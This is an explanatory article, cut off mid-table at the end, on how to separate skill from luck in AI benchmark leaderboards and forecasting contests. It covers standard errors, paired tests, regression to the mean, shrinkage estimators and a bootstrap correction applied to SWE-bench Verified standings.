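# Telling skill from luck in AI benchmark leaderboards and forecasting contests

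## What do skill and luck mean in a ranking?

An AI leaderboard ranks systems by their scores on a shared set of tasks, known as a benchmark. A forecasting contest ranks people or programs by the accuracy of the probabilities they give to future events. In both, small differences often decide the top places, and chance alone can produce them. Statisticians, together with researchers who study investment funds and human forecasters, have developed methods for judging how much of a lead reflects ability.

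SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed its standings of 27 February 2026, when two entrants tied for first place with 396 problems solved (79.2%) and a third solved 394 (78.8%). Both leaders ran Claude 4.5 Opus inside different agent software, while the third-place entrant used another company's model. The two-problem gap could easily have closed or reversed if the benchmark's makers had picked a slightly different 500 problems.

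An entrant's skill is the average score it would get over an unlimited number of tasks of the kind the benchmark samples. Xu and colleagues call this the true mean score. Nobody can observe it. A leaderboard shows the average from one particular set of tasks and runs, and luck is the difference between that average and the entrant's skill.

### The parts of a score

A simple model splits the score into three parts:

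observed score = skill + shared difficulty + individual noise

Shared difficulty is the effect on scores of a task set that happens to be harder or easier than usual. Every entrant faces the same tasks, so subtracting one entrant's score from another's removes this effect, and the ranking depends only on skill and individual noise.

Suppose model A has a skill of 76% and model B a skill of 75%, and unusually hard tasks lower every model's score by 4 points. A loses another 1.5 points to unlucky runs, while B gains 1 point from tasks that happen to suit it. A then scores 70.5% and B scores 72%. Because the hard tasks lowered both scores equally, B's 1-point deficit became a 1.5-point lead entirely through individual noise.

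The cancelling works only if everyone answers the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a student who scored 60% on last year's exam and another who scored 50% on this year's. The first student may have had an easier exam. If both had taken the same exam, the ten-point gap would be much stronger evidence of a difference in skill. Forecasting contests have this problem whenever entrants can choose which questions to answer.

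The model is also a simplification, since a hard task rarely lowers every entrant's score by the same amount. A bug in an obscure library may defeat one system and barely affect another. These differences count as individual noise, so a ranking on shared tasks still depends partly on luck in which tasks were chosen. Because a winner is an entrant with a high observed score, its noise was probably in its favour, so winners tend to score lower next time (regression to the mean). This effect is stronger when many similar entrants compete.

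### Where the noise comes from

The choice of tasks affects a system's score even if the system always gives the same answers. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. A new set of 100 questions would typically change either count by about 5, so a gap of 2 means little. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall "Intelligence Index", and the question counts listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* range from 40 in physics to 3,000 in general knowledge.

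Language models also give different answers to the same question, because they usually pick each word partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Wang calls this prediction noise and the noise from the choice of questions data noise. Their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up to the total variance. Averaging many runs on the same questions reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. This is still worth doing, because prediction noise was typically the larger of the two when Wang compared models in pairs on the same questions. Artificial Analysis runs its 40 physics questions five times each and its 3,000 knowledge questions once.

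In forecasting contests, the events add noise. A 70% forecast of rain may be exactly right even if the day stays dry. Outcomes can also depend on one another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a set of questions about US politics in 2025, answered in 2023, when the presidential election looked like an even bet. A forecaster who assumes one winner and fits every other answer to that assumption has a 50% chance of doing very well on the whole set. Fifty questions that depend on one election therefore provide far less information about skill than fifty unrelated ones.

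The answers then need scoring. Automatic tests can score coding tasks, normally with the same result each time. Another AI model often judges free-form answers, and some rankings rely on human votes. A judge whose score for the same answer changes from one reading to the next adds noise, while one that consistently scores long answers higher adds bias.

### Errors that more tasks do not cure

Averaging over more tasks reduces luck, but it doesn't reduce systematic distortions, which are errors that push scores the same way every time. A judge that favours long-winded models, for example, will favour them on the thousandth task just as it did on the first. The best-known distortion in AI is contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into a model's training data. Suppose contamination lifts a model's score from 70% to 80%. Testing it on ten thousand more leaked questions would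 measure the 80% very precisely, but wouldn't correct the ten-point error.

The usual defence is to keep questions or answers private, and Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on such tests. But Xu and colleagues point out that picking the top scorer on a private benchmark still rewards lucky draws.

AI forecasters face leaks of their own. Testing them on real future events takes months, so researchers often use past events and try to hide the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found this hard to do:

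- A web search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics, although the date acquired that meaning only in January 2021.
- Developers' stated end dates for training data were unreliable, because some models appeared to know about later events.
- Some questions revealed their own answers. If a question asks whether a country will have a civil war before 2036, and a researcher in 2024 already has the answer, the answer must be yes. Early resolution of this sort affected at least 3.8% of one dataset, and at least 10% of another was trivial to forecast for a similar reason.
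- Many questions came from sites where people had already posted forecasts, which a model could copy and so "match" human accuracy.

A leak that helps every AI entrant equally acts like shared difficulty and doesn't change their order. It still invalidates a comparison with humans, who didn't benefit from it. If the leak helps some AI entrants more than others, it also distorts their ranking.

### Skill at a defined kind of task

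Even a perfect measurement would show only which entrant is best at the tasks the benchmark samples. On 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests, and five other models shared first place on the remaining six. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on both science tests, by 63% to 59% on 70 research tasks and by 72% to 61% on the physics questions. The 1-point overall lead therefore depended partly on Artificial Analysis's decision to give science a quarter of the weight.

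By 17 November newer models held the top two places, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Five days later Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a site where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. Gemini 4 Carbon was first there, 7 rating points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. On software and IT prompts alone, its lead over Gemini 4 Argon was 1 point, and Claude Opus 4.7 was fifth instead of tenth.

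The research organisation Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Chance may explain some of the smaller changes in rank, but a fall from first to eighth more likely reflects a change in what people are measuring.

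### Putting a number on the noise

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average score. For tasks that an entrant either passes or fails, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share passed and N is the number of tasks. If a model passes 75% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or about 1.9 percentage points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of N, halving it takes four times as many tasks.

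This formula treats the tasks as independent random draws from a much larger imagined pool. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the result beside every score, but warns about clusters of related questions, such as several about the same passage. On popular benchmarks, standard errors that allowed for clusters could be more than three times as large as those from the simple formula. Published standard errors also tend to leave out sources of noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's 2026 finding that the standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

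A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, here from 71.2% to 78.8%. If someone repeated the whole test many times with fresh tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's skill. Arena shows margins beside its ratings. In one snapshot, the top two models are both from Google, with ratings of 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5. The leader's margin is wider because it has only 4,273 votes, compared with 20,779 for the second model. Arena's ranking method uses overlapping margins to give each model a range of possible places, and both of these models could place anywhere from first to third.

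A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two entrants had equal skill. People often misread it as the probability that the entrants have equal skill. Suppose a second model passes 78% of a different set of 500 tasks. The standard error of the 3-point gap is about 2.7 points and the p-value is about 0.26, so equally good models would differ by at least this much roughly one time in four. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05.

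If both models instead take the same 500 tasks, they might get the same result on 455, with the second model alone passing 30 and the first alone passing 15. The gap is still 3 points, but its standard error drops to 1.3 points and the p-value to about 0.03, because comparing the models task by task removes the variation caused by differences in difficulty that affect both.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. You draw one of the 500 results at random, put it back, and repeat until you have drawn 500. Some tasks will turn up two or three times and others never. You then calculate the score for this new set and repeat the process several thousand times. The scores will scatter around 75%, typically missing it by about 1.9 points, which matches the formula's answer. The bootstrap is therefore unnecessary for a plain average, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* argues.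 It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a place in a ranking. In that case, you redraw the tasks many times, rank all the entrants again each time, and count how often each one comes first.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong on a single question, so contests need scoring rules designed for probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and minus infinity if the forecaster called the outcome impossible. Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability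 they believe.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also uses a peer score. In its basic form, the score takes the difference between the forecaster's log score and the average log score of the other entrants on the same question, and multiplies it by 100. A positive score means the forecaster did better than that average. Subtracting the average removes the difficulty all entrants shared on each question, which helps when comparing entrants who answered different questions, but it is still easier to score well against weak opponents.

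None of these rules can remove the luck of a single outcome. Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and a contest has only two forecasters. The accurate one says 70%, and the poor one says 40%.

| Score | Accurate forecast (70%) | Poor forecast (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if it rains | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Brier, if it stays dry | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Log, if it rains | −0.36 | −0.92 |
| Log, if it stays dry | −1.20 | −0.51 |
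| Peer, if it rains | +56 | −56 |
| Peer, if it stays dry | −69 | +69 |

It stays dry on three in ten such days, and on those days the poor forecaster wins under every rule. Over many such days, the accurate forecaster's Brier score would average 0.21 and the poor forecaster's 0.30.

Serious contestants are usually close in skill, so luck can affect their order even after many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who says 60% for events whose true chance is 50%. This mistake worsens the forecaster's Brier score by an average of only 0.01 per question, while the luck of each outcome moves the score by about 0.1. After 100 questions, this forecaster still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. After 400 questions, the chance is 2%.

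MacKay won a university mathematics department's forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of more than about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, and MacKay thought the win was probably luck.

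## How far should a winner be expected to fall back?

A winner's lead over the average entrant is partly skill and partly luck, and only the skill should carry over to a new set of tasks. The share that carries over depends on how much the entrants differ in skill compared with the noise in their scores.

Suppose the skills of 100 models on a leaderboard are normally distributed, with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the models lie between 73% and 77%. Each model takes 500 tasks, which gives its score a standard error of 1.94 points. The top score should then be about 82%, but the model that gets it should have a skill of only about 78.6%. On 500 new tasks of the same difficulty, the winner should lose nearly half of its 7-point lead over the average.

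### Reliability and the size of the fall

Suppose one of these models scores 79%. It could have a skill of 77% and 2 points of good luck, or a skill of 81% and 2 points of bad luck. Both kinds of luck are equally likely, but 77% models are about 55 times as common in this field as 81% models. More than nine in ten models that score 79% have a skill below 79%.

The score model from the previous section gives the size of the effect. Skill and noise are independent, so their variances add up. The skills have a variance of 2² = 4 and the noise has a variance of about 3.75 (the square of 1.94), which makes 7.75 for the observed scores. Shared difficulty again cancels out. Reliability is the share of the total that comes from skill:

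reliability = variance of skill / variance of observed scores = 4 / 7.75 ≈ 0.52

When skill and noise are both normal, an entrant's expected skill keeps exactly this share of its distance from the average:

expected skill = average + reliability × (score − average)

For the model that scored 79%, this gives 75 + 0.52 × 4, or about 77.1%.

Reliability is also the expected correlation between two rounds of a contest. If the same models take 500 new tasks and their skills haven't changed, skill is the only thing their two scores have in common. The covariance between the rounds is therefore the variance of skill, 4. Dividing by the variance of the scores in each round, 7.75, gives a correlation of 0.52. The correlation between the scores and the skills themselves is higher, √0.52 or 0.72, because only the scores contain noise.

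### The expected top score

The observed scores have a standard deviation of √7.75, or 2.78 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The top score should therefore be about 2.51 × 2.78 ≈ 7.0 points above the average. Multiplying by the reliability gives 3.6 points of skill, and the other 3.4 points are the winner's curse.

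The most skilled model in the field should be about 2.51 × 2 = 5.0 points above average in skill. The model in first place is, on average, 1.4 points less skilled than that, because it often isn't the most skilled one.

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of entrants. This table varies the size of the field while keeping the spread of skill and the noise fixed. The values for 500 and 10,000 models use calculations from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014).

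| Models | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Top score above average (points) | Winner's skill above average | Luck in the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The winner of a bigger field is, on average, both more skilled and luckier. Luck makes up 48% of the winner's lead in every row, because that share depends only on reliability. A popular shortcut for the expected maximum, √(2 ln n), gives 3.03 for 100 entrants and would put the top score 8.4 points above the average. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against using it unless the number of entrants is enormous.

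All of this assumes that the noise is normal and independent from one model to the next. On a shared benchmark, the noise is usually correlated because similar models tend to fail the same tasks. If half of the noise variance in the example were common to all 100 models, that half would cancel out, as shared difficulty does. The top score would then be 6.1 points above the average, with 1.9 points due to luck instead of 3.4. Xu and colleagues allow for such correlations when they estimate the winner's curse on real benchmarks, and their estimate for the tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points.

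### Falling back without getting worse

Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, first noticed regression to the mean in seeds. Large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves, and very small seeds produced offspring larger than themselves. For *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. On average, the children were two-thirds as far from the typical height as their parents were. Galton attributed this to inheritance from more distant and more ordinary ancestors, which diluted the parents' contribution.

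But the same data also show the effect in the other direction. The parents of unusually tall people were only about a third as far above the typical height as their children were. The fraction is smaller because Galton averaged each couple's heights, and averages of two people vary less than individual heights. Children can't pass their height back to their parents, so heredity alone doesn't explain the pattern. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, stresses that the effect is statistical and applies to any repeated measurement.

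Senn illustrates this with simulated blood pressure readings for 1,000 people, taken twice with no treatment in between. The two sets have nearly the same average and spread. In the first set, 285 people are above the threshold for high blood pressure. A clinic that called back only those 285 would find that their average had dropped by more than 2 units, and might attribute the drop to whatever treatment it had given them. It would not see the people whose readings had risen above the threshold.

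Leaderboards select which models people look at in the same way. In the 100-model example, the first-round winner drops from about 82% to an expected 78.6% in the second round. The second-round winner also scores about 82%, and its expected first-round score is about 78.6%. Someone who follows the first winner sees a decline, and someone who looks up the second winner's earlier score sees a rise, although no model has changed.

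A winner's lower second score is evidence of a real decline only if the drop is larger than luck can explain. A winner that scored 82% has an expected second score of 78.6%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points because its skill is still uncertain and the new round adds noise. Any score from about 74% to 83% would be unremarkable, and the winner has only about an 8% chance of matching or beating its first score. In medicine, Senn's remedy is to use a comparison group selected in the same way. For a leaderboard, the equivalent is to check whether the winner fell further than other models with similar first-round scores.

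The same reasoning applies to the field as a whole. If the reliability is 0.52 and the rounds correlate at only 0.1 in a field of 100, noise is unlikely to explain the low correlation. Either the models' skills changed or the two rounds tested different skills. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this argument to whether irrelevant text added to a prompt disrupts different models on the same test questions. On one benchmark, the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have produced an observed correlation of at least 0.22. The observed correlations were close to zero, so noise couldn't have hidden a shared pattern of that size.

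### Why a closely matched field is more of a lottery

The noise in the example comes from the 500 tasks and would be about the same for any group of models that score near 75%, but the spread of skill varies from group to group. With a spread of 4 points instead of 2, reliability rises to 0.81. The top score is then 11.1 points above the average, with only 2.1 of those points due to luck. If all 100 models were equally skilled, reliability would be zero. The winner would still finish about 4.9 points above the average, but would be expected to lose that entire lead in the next round.

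In their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are equally spaced. Someone estimates each value with error and picks the option with the highest estimate. When the true values are identical, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and the pick is right a third of the time. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring options, the shortfall drops to 0.54 and the pick is right 73% of the time. With a gap of three, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Because of a simulation error, the original 2006 paper reported a shortfall of only 0.22 for a gap of one.

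Leading AI models are often closely matched. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to systems' answers on four sets of prompts. With all systems included, differences between them accounted for between 4% and 19% of the variation in individual scores. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, the share fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets. Averaging over many prompts makes the final score more reliable than a single judgement, but the closer the systems are, the more prompts are needed to reach the same reliability.

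### Estimating reliability from one round

If a leaderboard publishes its scores and standard errors, readers can estimate the variance of skill by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores (7.75 − 3.75 = 4 in the example). This only works if the standard errors are right, and published ones are often too small, which would make reliability look too high.

Splitting the tasks in half avoids relying on the standard errors. An evaluator divides the 500 tasks at random into two sets of 250, scores every model on each set, and correlates the two lists of scores. Each half has twice the noise variance of the full test, so in the example the correlation should be 4/(4 + 7.5), or about 0.35. That is the reliability of a 250-task test. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of a test k times as long:

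new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.35 and k = 2, the formula gives 0.52 for the full 500 tasks. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a real case with almost the same numbers. The researchers split a survey's respondents into random halves 1,000 times and compared how the questions ranked in each half. For differences by political ideology, the two rankings correlated at 0.35, which implies about 0.52 for the full sample, though the formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

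The result of a single split depends partly on chance, so researchers usually average over many. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026), for example, averages over 20 random splits. Averaging doesn't make up for having few entrants, because every split reuses the same ones. With only ten models, a true correlation of 0.35 could easily come out anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8 on one split. Related tasks also need to stay in the same half. If questions about one passage end up in both halves, the halves share some of their luck and the test looks more reliable than it is.

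The Spearman–Brown formula also predicts how much adding tasks would improve reliability. Doubling the example to 1,000 tasks would raise reliability from 0.52 to 0.68 and cut the luck in the top score from 3.4 points to 1.9. With 2,000 tasks, reliability would be 0.81. It would take roughly 4,200 tasks to reach 0.90, about the level that the eye-movement researchers cite for the TOEFL English exam.

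The formula assumes that all the noise averages out as tasks are added, but a single AI judge's preference for one system's style doesn't. Anand shows that reliability then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of the judge's particular preferences)

If those preferences had a standard deviation of 1 point in the example, reliability could not exceed 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, Anand estimates a ceiling of 0.798 for a single judge drawn from six current models. Adding judges raises the ceiling. It also rose, to an estimated 0.986, when judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each one. The judges tended to favour whichever answer came first, so each pair had to be shown in both orders.

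### Shrinking the scores

Once an evaluator knows the reliability, they can correct the leaderboard by moving every score towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example, 82% becomes 78.6% and 70% becomes 72.4%. If the evaluator estimates the spread of skill from the scores themselves instead of assuming it, the method is a form of empirical Bayes.

The best-known version comes from the statisticians James and Stein, who published it in 1961. When the scores all have the same noise and are shrunk towards their own average, the rule is:

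estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (score − average)

Here k is the number of entrants and V is the sum of their squared distances from the average, divided by the noise variance. In the example V should be about 205, so the rule keeps 1 − 97/205, or 53%, of each model's distance from the average, very close to the true reliability of 0.52. With at least four entrants and independent normal noise, the estimates have a lower total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true skills are.

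Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the rule on baseball, using 18 players' batting averages after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The rule kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. On the scale they used, total squared error fell from 17.56 with the raw averages to 5.01 with the shrunken ones, and the shrunken average was the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

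Shrinkage can change the order of a leaderboard a great deal when some scores are noisier than others, though it leaves the order unchanged if every score is equally noisy. Efron and Morris also looked at rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate had a very large standard error, and shrinkage dropped it to twelfth. The second-place city had a much more precise measurement and moved up to first. The same correction can be applied to a ranking such as Arena's, where new models have far fewer votes than established ones.

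### When shrinkage misleads

The James–Stein guarantee covers the total error, so shrinking can still make the estimate for an exceptional entrant worse. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be an unusually good hitter. He was batting .400 after 45 at-bats, which the rule shrank to .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was slightly worse than the raw one.

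One remedy is to limit how far the rule can move any score. With one limit, Clemente's estimate became .334 and the total error for all 18 players fell further, to about 4.5. A tighter limit gave Clemente .351 but raised the total error to about 5.8, because it also limited the correction for players whose extreme scores were mostly luck.

Another remedy is to use what we know about the entrant from other evidence. Clemente had years of good results, and a new AI model might be much larger than its competitors. It makes more sense to shrink such an entrant's score towards the average of comparable entrants than towards the average of everyone. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) develops a general method for including this kind of information.

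The formula in that title deals with fields that don't follow a bell curve. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), a later paper by Efron, explores its use for correcting the largest of many estimates. The formula is:

expected skill = score + noise variance × slope of the log density at that score

The density describes how common each observed score is. Above the average, higher scores become rarer, so the slope is negative and the estimate moves down. For the bell-shaped field in the example, the slope at the winning score is −0.90, and 3.75 × −0.90 gives the same 3.4-point reduction as before.

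If the field has a long upper tail, in which scores become half as common with every 3-point increase, the slope there is −0.23 and the formula subtracts only about 0.9 points. Shrinking scores by a fixed proportion would badly underrate the leaders of such a field.

The formula is attractive because it needs only the distribution of observed scores and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of skill. But the slope has to be estimated at the winner's score, and few entrants score that high. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) describes the formula as a tool for estimating thousands of quantities at once, and most leaderboards have far fewer entrants. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out that Efron's version also assumes independent errors. Models tested on the same tasks don't have independent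 errors.

The best correction depends on how much the competitors differ. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several corrections in simulated experiments that each picked the best of several options. When the options differed widely, the winner's uncorrected score did best. When they were similar, it was better to pick the winner with one part of the data and score it with another.

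## How firmly do benchmarks separate the leading AI models?

Most public benchmarks can distinguish strong AI models from weak ones, but few have enough tasks to rank the leaders. The smallest difference a benchmark can detect depends on the number of tasks and on whether the evaluator compares the models task by task.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Overlap between two models' confidence intervals is a poor test of whether the models are tied, though readers often use it that way. In the earlier example, two models pass 75% and 78% of 500 tasks, and their 95% intervals run from 71.2% to 78.8% and from 74.4% to 81.6%. These intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of about 7.4 points, because the overlap rule adds the two margins. Independent errors partly cancel, so a gap of 5.3 points would be significant if the models had taken different tasks. If they took the same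 tasks and their results differ on only 45 of them, the threshold in a paired test is 2.6 points, which the actual 3-point gap exceeds.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the general formula:

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results across tasks. If r is 0.5 and the standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance, as doubling the number of tasks would. In the example, r is about 0.75.

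For tasks with a pass or fail result, the exact McNemar test serves the same purpose. It uses only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally skilled, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either model, and 45 of them would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 15 about 3.6% of the time.

Wang shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 points in a paired test, and only 2 to 4 points in a paired test that also averages many answers to each question. Readers who have only the published scores can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the standard error of the paired gap between two typical models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For a score of 79% on 500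 tasks, that standard error is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.6 points could easily be luck.

Leaderboards based on votes face the same issue. Arena's rule leaves the order of two models unresolved if their margins overlap, which for its top two would mean any gap below 15 points, the sum of their margins. The rule is cautious, since a direct test would need a gap of about 11 points if the errors were independent. Wang objects that a rating combines a model's votes against all its opponents, so a single margin can't describe every pair. Two models that behave alike may be easy to compare with each other but much harder to compare with an unusual third model.

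### Related tasks, short tests and repeated runs

The paired test still assumes that each task provides separate evidence. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* grouped the ten versions of each problem into one cluster, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. If a model's results within each cluster were identical, the benchmark would effectively have only 250 questions. The same adjustment applies to the gap between two models in a paired test.

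The usual formula for confidence intervals is less reliable on short tests because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found the intervals too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from clustered and paired versions of the formula also contained the true score too rarely on small tests.

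When a model solves all 15 problems of a mathematics competition, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The bootstrap also gives zero, because redrawing from 15 successes always produces 15 successes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Here, that interval runs from about 79% to 99.8%.

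The number of comparisons also matters. Six models make 15 pairs, and chance alone may produce a "significant" gap in one of them. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends the paired and clustered method to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions, concluding that claims about their order need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

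*Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates how much the variance of a model's score falls when the model answers each question more than once. It considers a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

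Repeated runs matter especially for coding agents, which take many steps and can go wrong early. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two agent programs and two randomness settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied when the randomness setting was zero. In one pair of runs at that setting, the outputs matched for the first 93 tokens (word fragments) and then diverged. The agent searched a single file in one run and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

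With the typical variation measured between runs, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These figures apply to performance on the same 500 tasks. To show that the improvement extends to other tasks, the evaluator also has to account for how much the results depend on which tasks were chosen.

Newer models' scores still vary between runs, some much more than others. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on 32 web applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 0.001 apart, but their scores typically varied by about 0.025 between runs. Claude Fable 5's varied by only 0.004. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) measured run-to-run noise of 0.87 to 4.00 points on subsets of two SWE-bench benchmarks. Some leaderboards now require repeated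 runs, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the minimum is five public trials of each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

### Re-ranking the whole leaderboard

Paired tests work well for two models chosen in advance. A leaderboard instead sorts everyone and draws attention to whoever came first, which brings in the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate both the inflation of the top scores and the uncertainty in the order from one set of resamples. For SWE-bench Verified, the procedure is:

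1. Make a table with a row for each of the 500 tasks and a column for each of the 173 entries.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of 268 rows. Keeping rows whole preserves the tendency of similar entries to fail the same tasks.
3. Rank all 173 entries on the drawn tasks.
4. For each place, record which entry holds it and how far its score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on all 500.
5. Repeat 5,000 times.

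The ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 rows, but it fails when entries are equally skilled. Suppose two models are equally skilled and one leads by 2 points through luck, with a standard error of 1.6 points on the gap. Each would have a 50% chance of winning on a new benchmark. The ordinary bootstrap treats the 2-point lead as real and puts the same model ahead in about 89% of resamples. This makes the ranking look firmer than it is and underestimates how much luck helped the winner.

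Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so a model with a lucky lead wins a smaller share of resamples. In this example the leader would win about 82% of resamples of 268 tasks and 58% of resamples of 12. But very small resamples hide real differences. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, one model was truly 10 points better than another, and its share of first places fell from 97% to 81% when they cut the resample from 268 tasks to 41. Before looking at the results, they settled on N^0.9 tasks, where N is the size of the benchmark. This compromise removes only part of the problem with ties.

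The score correction comes from step 4:

correction for a place = √(m/N) × average excess of the entries that held that place

Here m is the number of tasks in each resample. On SWE-bench Verified, the entry that came first in a resample beat its own score on the full benchmark by about 1.5 points on average. Smaller samples exaggerate luck, so the formula multiplies this by √(268/500), or 0.73, to get 1.1 points. The correction is calculated for each place rather than each entry, so the two entries tied for first each get the average of the corrections for first and second place. That average is 0.9 points, which lowers their scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

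The rank probability matrix records how often each entry finished in each place. An entry's rank interval covers the middle 80% of its finishes. To form tiers, Xu and colleagues go down the leaderboard and add each entry to the current tier if its rank interval and those of all entries already in the tier share at least one place. Otherwise, the entry starts a new tier.

The first of two checks on the score correction used 100 simulated leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which each entry's true skill was known. The winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction left an error of 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary bootstrap and 1.10 for a form of shrinkage that ignored the correlation between entries.

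The other check used real results from 14 benchmarks. Each benchmark's tasks were split in half at random, and the model that won on one half was scored on the other. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18. The correction was less accurate on tiny benchmarks. On one set of 50 instruction-following tasks, it left 3.2 of the 7.8 points of inflation in place, and on 50 airline customer-service tasks, it subtracted 1.6 points too many.

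### The standings on SWE-bench Verified

In the snapshot of 27 February 2026, these were the first five entries on the leaderboard:

| Agent and model | Score | Corrected score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
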